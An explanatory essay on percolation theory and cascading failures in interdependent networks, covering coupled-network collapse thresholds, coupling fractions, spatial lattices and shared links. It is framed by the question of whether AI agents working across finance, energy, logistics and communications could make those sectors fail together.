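# Cascades across interdependent networks, and whether AI agents could make separate sectors fail together

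## Networks, dependence and the ways two sectors can fail together

Would AI agents that work in finance, energy, logistics and communications at the same time make those sectors fail together? A sector here means a group of services that run as one system, such as the power stations, lines and control rooms that supply a country's electricity. The question belongs to the study of interdependent networks, which are systems whose parts stop working when parts of another system stop. The field's standard example is the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews the field's best-known result, that two networks that need each other can collapse more suddenly than either would alone.

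An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and takes actions through software, such as placing orders, making payments or changing control settings. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* also defines agents as having a degree of autonomy and adapting to changing inputs. A program that only answers questions is not an agent, because it affects the sector only when a person acts on the answer.

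For four sectors to fail together, something has to carry a failure from one to another or hit several at once. The presence of AI agents in all four is not enough by itself. Explaining what could cause such a joint failure requires a few ideas from network theory.

### Networks and percolation

A network is a set of nodes and the links between them. In a power grid, the nodes are stations and the links are lines. In a payment system, the nodes are banks and the links are the accounts through which they pay each other. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and k is the network's mean degree. The largest connected part of a network is called the giant component if it holds a sizeable share of all nodes.

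Percolation theory deals with how much damage a network can take before it breaks into small disconnected pieces. The tutorial *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) describes the simplest version, which removes nodes at random and checks whether a giant component remains. The share of nodes left after the initial damage is p, and the share still working at the end is S. A node counts as working only if it belongs to the giant component.

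In a ring of ten power stations, each station has a line to its two neighbours, so every node has degree 2. Removing station 1 leaves the other nine in one connected chain. Removing station 6 as well breaks the chain into two groups of four, and then removing station 9 splits one of those groups into a pair and a single station. Seven of the ten stations are undamaged, so p is 0.7, but the largest connected part has only four, so S is 0.4. A few lines across the ring would slow the decline, since most breaks would then leave another route.

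Large networks have a definite breaking point. For a random network, in which links fall between nodes by chance, Havlin and colleagues give the collapse threshold as p = 1/k, where p is the share of nodes that survive and k is the average number of links per node. Below that threshold, no giant component remains. A search that starts at a surviving node and moves outward link by link finds, on average, k further links at each new node. A share p of those links lead to surviving nodes, so each step finds about pk new nodes for every node found in the step before. If pk is less than 1, the search ends after a few steps and the connected piece stays small.

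The size of the giant component above the threshold follows from the formulas of Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks*. For a random network without any dependence between nodes, they reduce to

S = p × (1 − exp(−kS)).

A surviving node works if at least one of its links leads into the giant component, and exp(−kS) is the chance that none does. With k = 4, the working share S is about 0.98 before any damage. It falls to 0.40 when half the nodes are gone, to 0.09 when 70% are gone, and to zero at 75%. This collapse is gradual because S is already close to zero just before it reaches zero, whereas in an abrupt collapse it would drop there straight from a sizeable value.

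A network's robustness also depends on how evenly its links are spread. In some networks, a few hubs have many links while most nodes have few. *Network robustness and fragility* calculates that a network with roughly the Internet's distribution of links can lose more than 80% of its nodes at random before its giant component disappears. Such a network is much more fragile when someone deliberately removes the hubs.

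Percolation models leave out voltage, money and freight, and they assume that only the giant component works. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, extend this assumption to networks that depend on each other. It suits control computers fairly well, since a server with no route to the others cannot pass on instructions, but it is less suited to a power grid, where an isolated region with its own power stations can sometimes keep running. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) warns that purely topological assumptions, which consider only which nodes are connected, can mislead because failures in power and communications also spread through the way the systems operate.

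### Connectivity links and dependency links

All the links so far have been connectivity links, which join two nodes of the same network and carry power, data, goods or money between them. A dependency link means that one node stops working when another node, usually in a different network, stops.

Parshani and colleagues distinguish connectivity links from dependency links. A node that loses a neighbour at the end of a connectivity link can keep working as long as another route joins it to the rest of the network. Other routes don't help if it loses the node at the end of a dependency link. For example, a power station has connectivity links to other stations, and the control server it feeds has connectivity links to other servers, but the server has a dependency link to the station. If the station goes down, the server goes down too, however many other servers it can reach.

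Companies also have both kinds of link. In Parshani and colleagues' example, connectivity links represent trade between firms, while dependency links join firms with the same owner, because the failure of one may leave the owner unable to finance the rest. *Percolation of networks with directed dependency links* (2016) examines one-way dependence, as when subsidiaries depend heavily on a parent company that does not depend on them.

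The dependence is one-way if the server just draws power from the station. If the station also needs the server's instructions to run, the dependence is two-way, which engineers call interdependence. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, advise splitting an interdependence into its two one-way dependencies and studying each. They also distinguish direct from indirect dependence. A household that gets its water from an electric pumping station depends directly on the pumps and indirectly on the substation that powers them. Indirect dependence is easy to overlook, since the household has no contract with the substation and may not know it exists.

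Some nodes have no dependency link. Havlin and colleagues mention servers with emergency power supplies, which switch on when the local station shuts down. The coupling fraction, q, is the share of nodes in one network that depend on a node in another. For the servers, q is 1 if all of them would shut down with their stations and 0 if all of them could run on their own supplies.

### Three ways for two sectors to fail together

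Two sectors can fail together through a cascade, a chain in which each failure causes the next. CIPedia's glossary entry *Cascading Failure* quotes the usual definition for infrastructure, in which a disruption in one system makes a component fail in a second, and that failure then disrupts the second system. Grid engineers often use the word more narrowly, for the successive loss of equipment within one power system. A cascade between sectors spreads from one sector to those that depend on it. It can return and do more damage in the sector where it began only if the dependence is two-way.

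Two sectors can also fail together through a common cause, such as a shared component or flaw, without either making the other fail. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) gives a severe storm as an example. A faulty update to a program that both sectors run would have the same effect. This can happen even if the sectors have no dependency link and never do business with each other.

The last way two sectors can fail together is through a disturbance that travels through prices, orders or loads. Even if nothing has broken, a change in what one sector does can bring the other higher prices, a rush of orders or a heavier load. *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016) describes a company whose operating risks rise because of political events, and a second company that those events affect only through higher prices. Parshani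 and colleagues describe a similar process inside a single network, where traffic that cannot pass through an overloaded node takes other routes and may overload those. Such a disturbance can vary in degree, whereas a dependency link is all or nothing, as when a server loses power and shuts off. A factory whose electricity bill rises may pay it, slow down, switch fuel or close, depending on the size of the increase, the factory's reserves and what the people running it decide.

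Real failures mix these mechanisms. Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche note in *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures* (2008) that a common cause can start a cascade. They also describe escalation, in which a failure in one system makes an independent failure in another worse or slower to repair. Their example is the blackout of August 2003 in the United States and Canada. A failure in monitoring software prevented the containment of a power line incident that it had not caused, and the incident spread across the grid.

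The mechanisms are still worth distinguishing. Suppose a town loses both its electricity and its telephone service one evening. The telephone exchange may have lost its mains supply and then run down its battery. A lorry may have hit the bridge that carries both the power line and the telephone cable. Or the power cut may have prompted so many people to phone at once that the exchange, though undamaged and running on its battery, could not connect all the calls.

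Each cause leaves different evidence for an investigator. If the battery drained, the log shows the mains failing first and the exchange some hours later. If the bridge was the cause, both services stop in the same minute, and the telephones stay out of service even after the power company has restored supply by another route. If the exchange was overloaded, the records show far more calls than usual and no broken equipment.

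The repairs differ too. A bigger battery makes the exchange less dependent on the grid, but it doesn't help when the cable has fallen into the river. A second cable along another road removes the common cause, but the exchange can't use it without power. Neither does much about a flood of calls, which the company has to handle by rationing calls or adding capacity.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same distinction to AI in infrastructure. They distinguish a shared weakness that may bring down several services under similar conditions from disruption in one service that may contribute to failure in another, and they point out that correlation alone does not establish a cascade. For AI agents, this leaves three possibilities to investigate, each needing its own evidence. An operation may come to depend on the agent that runs it, and stop when the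 agent stops. Agents in unconnected sectors may run on the same model or cloud service and go wrong together. And agents that work as intended may pass a disturbance along by selling, reordering or rerouting in response to it.

### Physical, cyber, geographic and logical dependence

Engineers who study infrastructure have their own scheme for classifying these ties, from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). The paper cites the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis as signs that trouble in one infrastructure reaches others. Lewis and Petit call the scheme the most widely used in homeland security. Its four classes are given here with examples from the excerpts that Penn State World Campus reprints.

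| Class | What ties the two systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | One needs the material output of the other | A railway and a coal-fired power station, each of which supplies something the other needs |
| Cyber | One needs information that the other transmits | A power grid that relies on computerised control systems |
| Geographic | They stand close together | A power line and a fibre-optic cable under the same bridge |
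| Logical | Any other mechanism, often human decisions | Low petrol prices bring holidaymakers onto the roads and cause congestion |

One pair of systems can belong to several of these classes. The classes are types of connection between systems, and they roughly correspond to the ways systems fail, which are cascade, common cause and passed-on disturbance. Cascades spread through physical and cyber dependence, geographic closeness corresponds to common cause, and the petrol example is a disturbance passed on through a price.

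The four classes don't fit shared software well. Suppose a bank and a shipping company both use the same AI model. The model is a common cause much like the bridge, but it has no location that would put it in the geographic class. An analyst using the four classes would record a cyber dependency between each company and the model's supplier, but none between the two companies. Anyone who looked only for direct ties between finance and logistics would miss the risk that both could fail together.

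Logical dependence is the least developed of the four types. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly define it as any dependence that is not physical, cyber or geographic, and Petit and Lewis complain that it has become a catch-all for "human factors", which assessments rarely include. An AI agent that buys, sells or reroutes on a company's behalf takes over decisions of this kind. To study these dependences, Petit and Lewis would collect data that engineering models of infrastructure do not usually contain, including operating budgets, internal rules, and measures of how far an organisation's decisions anticipate events rather than react to them.

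## How mutual dependence turns gradual loss into sudden collapse

Budgets and internal rules are hard to put into equations, but dependency links are easier because each one is all or nothing. For some idealised networks, physicists can calculate exactly how far a cascade will go. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, including Havlin, published the standard model in *Nature* in 2010. In it, two networks depend on each other completely. Close to the collapse threshold, a little extra damage stops both networks entirely, when a sizeable part of each would otherwise have kept working.

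### The cascade stage by stage

Buldyrev's model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. A might be a country's power stations and B the servers that control them. Each station has one server as its partner, and if either stops, so does the other. The cascade runs as follows:

1. Random damage removes some of the stations in A and leaves a share p.
2. Surviving stations that have lost every route to A's giant component stop working.
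3. Every server whose station has stopped goes down too.
4. Servers that have now lost every route to B's giant component stop as well.
5. Their stations stop, which may cut off more of A, so the process returns to step 2. It ends when a full round stops nothing more.

*Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small example, described here in terms of stations and servers. Station 1 fails, and station 2 stops because its only connection to the rest of the grid was through station 1. Servers 1 and 2 then go down. Server 3 is undamaged and still has power, but it stops because its only route to the other servers ran through server 2. Station 3 stops with it.

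Damage keeps passing between the two networks because they are wired differently. Stations that fail together are often neighbours in A, but the servers that depend on them are scattered across B, so losing those servers breaks B in new places.

The model makes strong assumptions. Nodes are linked at random, independently in each network, and stations are paired with servers at random. Every node has exactly one partner and no backup, and nothing outside the giant component works. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a failed node cannot recover, which makes the outcome very sensitive to the initial damage. The model also assumes that no engineers step in to stop the cascade.

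With an average of four links per node in each network (k = 4), the stage-by-stage formulas of Havlin and colleagues give the following percentages of nodes still working. Odd stages cover losses in network A, and even stages cover losses in network B.

| Stage | 70% of nodes left after the damage | 60% left after the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 53 |
| 2 | 59 | 43 |
| 3 | 57 | 39 |
| 4 | 56 | 36 |
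| 6 | 56 | 33 |
| 8 | 56 | 30 |
| 10 | 56 | 27 |
| 12 | 56 | 22 |
| 14 | 56 | 11 |
| 15 | 56 | 0 |

If 70% of nodes survive the initial failure, the damage to a single network would stop at the first stage, with 65% of its nodes still working, and a coupled pair would lose a little more. If 60% survive, the single network would still stop at the first stage, with 53% working, but the coupled pair would fail completely.

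### Why the working share jumps to zero

Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011), in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?*, found a much shorter derivation of the result. They skip the stages of the cascade and determine which nodes can still be working at the end. A station and its server always work or fail together, so the pair can count as one node with two sets of links, one in A and one in B.

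Such a node works if it meets three conditions. It must have survived the initial damage, which has probability p. At least one of its A-links must lead to a working node, which has probability 1 − exp(−kS), just as in a single network. At least one of its B-links must lead to a working node too, with the same probability. Since the two networks have independent wiring, the probabilities multiply:

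S = p × (1 − exp(−kS))²

The formula for a single network is the same without the square. The square matters most when S is small. If 1% of nodes work and k is 4, a surviving node has about a 4% chance of being linked to a working node in A, but only about a 0.15% chance of being linked to one in both networks. Because 0.15% is less than the original 1%, a small working part cannot sustain itself.

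This can be shown on a graph with S on the horizontal axis, using a straight line whose height equals S and the curve p × (1 − exp(−kS))². The pair of networks can settle only where the curve meets the line. The curve and the line always meet at S = 0, which is total collapse. The table gives the height of the curve for k = 4 at three levels of damage.

| S (height of the line) | Curve, 70% of nodes left | Curve, 61.4% left | Curve, 55% left |
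|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

With 70% of nodes left, the curve starts below the line, rises above it before S reaches 0.2, and drops below it again at S = 0.56. The cascade starts at a higher S and stops at this second crossing. More damage lowers the whole curve. With 61.4% of nodes left, the curve only just touches the line, at S = 0.31, and with 55% left it stays below the line everywhere except at zero. The working solution therefore shrinks to 0.31 and then disappears, so S drops to zero without passing through the values in between.

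The curve for a single network, by contrast, rises steeply from zero and then bends over. As damage lowers the curve, the point where it crosses the line slides all the way down to zero, so the network collapses gradually.

The exact threshold takes a little algebra. Writing x for kS turns the formula into

pk = x / (1 − exp(−x))²

The right-hand side is large when x is either very small or big, and its lowest value is 2.4554, at x = 1.2564. If pk is below 2.4554, no positive value of x solves the equation, so the threshold is p = 2.4554/k. The working share there is S = 1.2564/k. Havlin and colleagues reached the same values by working through the stages. For a single network, the right-hand side is x / (1 − exp(−x)), which falls towards 1 as x shrinks to zero. Its threshold is therefore p = 1/k, and the working share falls to zero there without a jump.

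With an average of four links per node (k = 4), the pair collapses once about 39% of nodes are gone, compared with 75% for a single network. Just before the collapse, 31% of nodes still work, while a single network with the same damage would have 54% working. Even before any damage, a pair has no giant component if k is below 2.4554, whereas a single network only needs k to be above 1.

Simulations and a proof support the result without relying on the shortcut. Son and colleagues simulated thousands of pairs, adding nodes one at a time rather than removing them, and in each run the largest working cluster made one big jump, to about the predicted size. Jerrum and Makai (2019) proved the jump in *The Size of the Giant Joint Component in a Binomial Random Double Graph*, and credit Michael Molloy with an earlier proof for networks of equal mean degree. The threshold is slightly blurred in pairs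 of finite size, where Havlin and colleagues found a range of damage in which some simulated pairs collapse and others survive. The width of this range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nodes, so a pair with a hundred times as many nodes has a range a tenth as wide.

Jerrum and Makai's proof also shows that what looks like the model's harshest assumption, that nothing works outside the giant component, makes almost no difference to how much fails. In two large random networks, any group of nodes that is connected in both contains either a fixed share of all nodes or at most two. Two stations that are neighbours in A almost never have servers that are neighbours in B, so there are almost no small islands of stations and servers that could keep each other going. Such islands could keep much more working in a real country, where a town's substations and telephone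 exchanges are close together and connect to others nearby. Son and colleagues found that the jump disappears altogether on coupled lattices, in which every link is short.

*Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading* (Son, Bizhani and colleagues, 2011) gives each network its own mean degree, so the two factors in the formula differ. If A averages four links per node and B averages eight, the pair collapses when 55% of nodes are gone, and the working share falls from 22% to zero. If both average four, the collapse comes at 39% and the working share falls from 31%. If B is extremely dense, its factor is close to 1 and the formula reduces to that of a single network. Extra links in one network can thus partly offset the other's weakness, but A still needs an average of more than one link per node, however dense B is.

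### Three, four and more networks

Each additional network adds another condition that a node has to meet. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, proved that for n random networks with the same mean degree, all fully dependent on one another, the working share is

S = p × (1 − exp(−kS))ⁿ

The threshold follows in the same way as for two networks. Now pk = x / (1 − exp(−x))ⁿ, and the right-hand side is lowest where exp(x) = 1 + nx. For n = 1 the only solution is x = 0, which gives a gradual collapse. For every larger n there is a positive solution, and the collapse is abrupt. With k = 4 the results are:

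| Networks (n) | Value of pk at the threshold | Nodes removed at the collapse | Share working just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 75% | close to 0 |
| 2 | 2.46 | 39% | 31% |
| 3 | 3.09 | 23% | 48% |
| 4 | 3.51 | 12% | 58% |
| 5 | 3.82 | 4% | 67% |
| 6 | 4.07 | no working state | – |

With each added network, the collapse comes after less damage, while more of the system is still working. With four links per node, pk can't exceed 4, which is too low for six networks to work together even when undamaged.

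*Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks* (2011) compares networks arranged in a line, a star and a branching tree, and all three arrangements have the same threshold. Which network depends directly on which makes no difference, because each node belongs to a set of n partners, one in each network, and if one partner stops, they all do.

The exception is a loop of networks in which the dependency links don't lead back to the node they started from. Suppose a power station needs a server, the server needs a bank's payment system, and the payment system needs a different power station, which needs another server, and so on. One failure then spreads through a long chain of nodes through dependency links alone. Gao and colleagues calculate that for N nodes, about ln N initial failures would bring down almost everything, or about 14 failures in networks of a million nodes.

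Interdependent random networks need a minimum number of links per node to avoid collapsing at the first failure, partly because they always contain some nodes with a single link, which drop out as soon as their only neighbour does. Networks in which every node has the same number of links have no such nodes, and *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks* finds no minimum for them.

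Applied to finance, energy, logistics and communications, the calculation for n = 4 assumes that every bank belongs to a set with one power station, one depot and one server, all of which stop if any one of them does. A real bank has standby generators and more than one network provider, and it can usually keep working for a while when a depot closes, so the row for n = 4 does not give the breaking point of these four sectors. The calculated breaking point also depends as much on k as on the number of networks. With eight links per node instead of four, four networks collapse only when 56% of nodes are gone.

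Gao and colleagues present the model as a benchmark for testing more detailed simulations. They describe the formula as a bound, since networks that depend on each other only partly will be more robust. The formula does show how damage in several networks adds up when dependence is complete. The 12% in the table is damage to one network. Because losing a node also stops its three partners, random damage of just over 3% in each of the four networks at once would have the same effect.

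### Why hubs stop protecting coupled networks

Hubs protect a single network against random failures, which rarely hit them, but they make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable. Havlin and colleagues simulated pairs of 50,000-node networks, all with an average of four links per node. The pairs with links spread most unevenly among nodes collapsed first, and those in which every node had exactly four links lasted longest.

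The first reason they give is that a hub's partner is a random node in the other network, where most nodes have few links. A power station with fifty lines may depend on a server with only two links, and if that server loses both its neighbours, the station stops and all fifty lines go dead. The second reason is that if a few nodes have very many links and the average stays the same, more of the others must have very few, and these are easy to cut off.

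In one calculated example, more than half of a network's nodes have just two links, a few have very many, and the average is about 3.6. A very large network of this kind, on its own, keeps a giant component under random damage unless every node is lost. Two such networks, with each node paired at random with one in the other, collapse once about 25% of nodes are gone. Two ordinary random networks with the same average number of links would last until about 31%.

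The harm comes from how nodes are paired across the two networks. Buldyrev, Shere and Cwilich (2010), in *Interdependent networks with correlated degrees of mutually dependent nodes*, modelled the case where each node has exactly as many links as its partner, so that hubs depend on hubs. With this pairing, two networks of the same kind keep working until about 68% of nodes are gone, and the collapse becomes gradual. In their model, matching partners this way makes a pair of networks more robust unless all nodes have the same degree, in which case it changes nothing. For ordinary random networks, it lowers the minimum mean degree at which a pair can work from 2.46 to 1.71.

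Buldyrev and colleagues expect hubs in real systems to depend on other hubs more often than they would by chance. A major substation, for example, is more likely to depend on a well-connected control centre than on a server at the end of a single cable. Where hubs are paired this way, the 2010 model overstates the danger because it pairs nodes at random. An assessor would need to know how well connected the partners of the most important nodes are, which a count of dependency links doesn't show.

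### The plateau before the drop

In the first table, the pair with 60% of its nodes left lost nine percentage points at stage 2 but only 1.4 at stage 8. The losses then grew again, and the rest failed in the last few stages. The slow stretch in the middle is much longer closer to the threshold. In simulations of networks with 128,000 nodes, Havlin and colleagues found that the giant component stayed almost the same size for many stages, then settled there in some runs and fell to zero in others.

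Zhou, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks*, explain the plateau by counting how many new failures each failure causes. At first both networks are well connected, so each failure causes fewer than one new failure on average and the cascade slows. As nodes fail, the networks thin and this number rises. Near the threshold, it reaches about one when only a few nodes are failing at each stage. It stays there while each small group of failures causes another of about the same size. But each loss thins the networks slightly, so eventually each failure causes clearly more than one other and the collapse speeds up.

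Dilmoney and colleagues compare the cascade to a population in which each individual has one child on average. Such a population rises and falls by chance and may die out, which corresponds to the cascade stopping and the networks surviving. They contrast this with an epidemic, which slows as it spreads because fewer people are left to infect, whereas in coupled networks each failure makes the next more likely.

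The length of the plateau depends on the number of nodes, N. A cascade that has lasted for T stages typically has about T nodes failing at each stage, so about T² have failed in total. These losses raise the number of new failures each failure causes by an amount proportional to T²/N. Over T stages that adds up to T³/N, which becomes noticeable when T is about the cube root of N. For a million nodes, the plateau lasts roughly a hundred stages. The 2010 paper had reported a fourth root. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of one theoretical threshold for all simulated pairs of networks, although each pair has a slightly different threshold.

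The same reasoning gives the probability that a small disturbance at the threshold will collapse both networks. Dilmoney and colleagues find that this probability depends only on the cube of the number of initial failures, divided by the number of nodes, N. A pair of networks with eight times as many nodes therefore needs twice as many initial failures for the same chance of collapse.

The plateau also appears in a physical experiment. *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems* (2024) describes two superconducting networks in which current flows within each network and heat passing between them acts as the dependency link. *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (Xue, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cube-root rule holds in that experiment and in several theoretical models.

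A system close to its threshold gives some warning. *Avalanche Collapse of Interdependent Networks* (Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues, 2012) shows that the average number of nodes brought down by a single failure grows without limit as a working pair approaches the threshold. With k = 4, going from 65% of nodes left to 62% lowers the working share from 46% to 37%, a drop three times as large as the damage that caused it. Baxter and colleagues find no such warning when a collapsed pair approaches the threshold, so a pair that regains its links one by one would stay in fragments until a giant component suddenly reappeared.

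The warning is easy to miss during the plateau because only a tiny share of nodes fails at each stage and the total hardly changes. Whether anyone could use this time to respond depends on how long each stage lasts, which the model doesn't specify. A server without a backup battery fails as soon as its power station stops, while a power station that has lost its control server may run for hours before anything goes wrong.

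## What makes the collapse of coupled networks abrupt or gradual

In Buldyrev's model, every node has a partner, the partner can be anywhere, the two networks have almost no links in common, and no node has its own supply. Real sectors meet these conditions only in part. Physicists have relaxed them one at a time, and most of the changes can turn the sudden drop into a gradual decline. Dependency links that span very short distances remove the sudden drop, while longer ones can make it larger.

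### How much of each network depends on the other

Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, gave only some of the nodes a partner. When the fraction of nodes with a partner, q, was high, the pair still collapsed abruptly, and when it was low, the collapse became gradual. In their simulations of random networks A and B, with 800,000 nodes and an average of 2.5 links per node, the collapse was abrupt when 70% of A's nodes depended on B and 60% of B's depended on A. It was gradual when those shares were 20% and 75%, although damage still passed back and forth between the networks in stages.

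They compare this to a liquid turning into gas. At ordinary pressure, the density changes suddenly when the liquid boils, but above a critical pressure it changes smoothly. Nodes without partners act like pressure, and with enough of them the networks collapse gradually.

For two random networks with the same k and the same q, Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, calculate where the change happens:

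critical q = 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1) / k

The collapse is abrupt when q, which measures how much the networks depend on each other, is above a critical value, and gradual when q is below it. The critical value is 0.5 with four links per node (k = 4) and 0.61 with eight, so denser networks can depend on each other more before the collapse becomes abrupt. The figures below come from solving the equations for k = 4 when random damage hits both networks at once.

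| Coupling fraction (q) | Nodes removed from each network at the collapse | Share working just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 41% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | close to 0 |
| 0.25 | 67% | close to 0 |
| 0 | 75% | close to 0 |

The top row shows the same collapse that occurred at 39% when only one network lost nodes, because if each network loses 22% of its nodes at random, about 39% of the pairs lose at least one member. The jump also shrinks steadily as q falls, so making nodes independent helps even when far fewer than half of them are independent.

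Dependence can be stronger in one direction than the other. Parshani and colleagues find that if every server needs its power station and both networks have the same mean degree, the collapse becomes gradual once fewer than 21% of the stations need their servers. The servers' network then shrinks smoothly to nothing while part of the grid keeps working. At exactly 21%, with four links per node, the last of the servers' giant component disappears when 54% of the stations are gone, and 20% of the stations still work.

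Havlin and colleagues found the same change from abrupt to gradual in simulated networks with hubs. *Percolation of Partially Interdependent Scale-free Networks* (2012) also reports a mixed case in such networks, where the working share drops suddenly and then shrinks smoothly to zero. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review by Valdez, Shekhtman, Buldyrev, Havlin and colleagues, describes a similar two-step collapse when the hubs have no dependency links. The first drop leaves a connected core of hubs.

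### Geography and the length of dependency links

Links in random networks form regardless of distance, whereas power lines and cables mostly join nearby places. Physicists usually represent a network of this second kind as a square lattice, in which each node links to its four nearest neighbours. Son and colleagues took two copies of the same lattice, made each node depend on the node at the same spot in the other copy, and deleted links at random, separately in each. The pair collapsed gradually, and slightly less sharply than a single lattice does.

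Son and colleagues measured sharpness with an exponent, β. If d is the distance between p and the collapse threshold, S shrinks in proportion to d^β as d goes to zero. In a single random network, β = 1 and S falls to zero in a straight line. A smaller β means that more of the loss comes close to the threshold, and β = 0 would be a jump. They found a β of 0.172 for the coupled pair of lattices and 0.139 for a single lattice. Bringing p a hundred times closer to the threshold cuts S to 1% of its earlier value in a random network, 53% in a single lattice and 45% in the coupled pair. The collapse is therefore already steep in a single lattice, and this kind of coupling makes it slightly less steep.

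A gradual collapse can still happen after little damage. In the pair of lattices that each kept 60% of their links, the giant component disappeared after random damage to 4% of the nodes.

In *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012) found that the result changes if partners can be further apart. They left all links in place and gave each node a random partner within a set distance, the dependency length. The collapse was gradual when this distance was less than about eight times the length of a single connectivity link, and abrupt when it was longer.

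| Largest distance between partners | Nodes removed from one lattice at the collapse | Type of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | gradual |
| about 8 units | 26% | change from gradual to abrupt |
| no limit | 32% | abrupt, from 60% working |

The two findings are compatible because Son and colleagues studied a dependency length of zero. The exchange corrected the belief that coupling always makes a collapse more abrupt.

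The change comes from how failure spreads at the edges of holes. Random damage leaves some areas sparser than others, and near the threshold a sparse area may become disconnected and fail as a whole. Suppose a hole as wide as the dependency length opens in lattice A. The nodes of B right beside its edge have about half of their possible partners inside the hole, so about half of them fail. Fewer fail further from the edge, and none fail beyond the dependency length. If the strip along the edge is now too sparse to stay connected, it fails in both lattices and the hole grows. The next strip then fails in the same way, so one hole can destroy both lattices.

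With shorter dependency links, the lattices already contain many holes of the necessary size before the edge of any hole starts to move. The edges then advance from many places and can stop at any point, so the share of the network that still works shrinks in steps.

Li and colleagues also tested a straight gap, as wide as the dependency length, along one side of a lattice. When that length exceeded about 38 units, the gap spread through lattices that had no other damage.

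Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023), in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks*, describe a wider range of conditions in which the pair survives random damage but not localized damage. Removing every node within a critical radius opens a hole that spreads until nothing works, while a smaller hole does not spread. The critical radius depends on the dependency length and on how much of the network is intact, but not on the size of the system. In this respect, a country-sized network would be no safer than a regional one. In the random networks of the previous section, by contrast, the number of initial failures needed at the threshold grew with the number of nodes.

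If neighbouring substations were 20 km apart, eight lattice units would be 160 km. A telephone exchange that draws power from a local substation is well within that distance, but a national control room or a remote data centre may not be. However, the figure of eight applies to a regular lattice with full coupling and is not a safety standard for a real grid.

Long connectivity links can have the same effect as long dependency links. Valdez and colleagues review a model in which nodes that depend on each other share a location, but the links within each network vary in length. Once the typical link is long enough, the collapse is abrupt because the links carry damage to distant places. Transmission lines that cross a country could spread damage this way even if every substation depended only on nearby equipment.

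### Weak coupling over long distances, and more than two networks

Bashan and colleagues placed no limit on the distance between partners in two lattices and instead lowered the coupling fraction, q. Random networks with k = 4 stop collapsing abruptly when q falls to 0.5, but the lattices collapsed abruptly at any q above zero. At q = 0.5, about half of each lattice was still working just before the collapse.

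Coupled lattices can collapse abruptly because a single lattice breaks up steeply near its threshold. As the lattice nears that threshold, losing a few more nodes cuts off a much larger number, and the ratio between the two grows without limit. Each lost node has a partner in the other lattice with probability q. However small q is, close enough to the threshold one failure in lattice A cuts off so many other nodes that the resulting failures in lattice B cause, on average, more than one new failure in A. In a random network the ratio stays finite, so a low enough q prevents the cascade from growing this way.

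Lowering q postpones the collapse. Fully coupled lattices fail once each has lost 17% of its nodes, and this threshold approaches the 41% of a single lattice as q approaches zero. The result also depends on partners being far apart. According to earlier work cited in *Robustness of a Network Formed of Spatially Embedded Networks* (Shekhtman, Berezin and colleagues, 2014), the critical length for two lattices with a limited dependency length rises above eight units as q falls.

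Shekhtman and colleagues joined more lattices in fully dependent pairs, arranged in a chain or star. The critical length fell quickly as the number of lattices grew. With eleven, it was one unit, so dependence on the nearest neighbours was enough for an abrupt collapse. When the dependence formed a loop, even three lattices, each depending on the other two, collapsed totally at a high coupling fraction with partners no more than one unit apart.

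The collapse was milder in one arrangement that Bashan and colleagues modelled, a central lattice coupled to several outer ones with q = 0.2. When there were many outer lattices, the central one collapsed first. The outer ones then shrank suddenly but kept working, because each lost only the nodes that depended on the centre.

### Links that two networks share

If a communications cable runs alongside every power line, stations that are neighbours in the grid also have neighbouring servers. The two networks then break in the same places, and less damage passes between them. *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (Radicchi, 2015) separates the links of two coupled networks into those that exist in both and those that exist in only one.

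In his equations, a node belongs to the working cluster if it has either a shared link to a working node or separate links to working nodes in A and in B. In the standard model, a small working cluster dies out because each node needs a working link in both networks. A shared link only has to lead to one working node, as in a single network. The collapse is therefore gradual when shared links matter most and abrupt when separate links do.

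Radicchi tested this by using one random network of 10,000 nodes for both layers, so every link was shared. He then swapped the labels of a growing share of nodes in one layer, which destroyed the overlap without changing either layer's structure. As he swapped more labels, the collapse changed from gradual to a mixture of gradual and abrupt, and then to abrupt.

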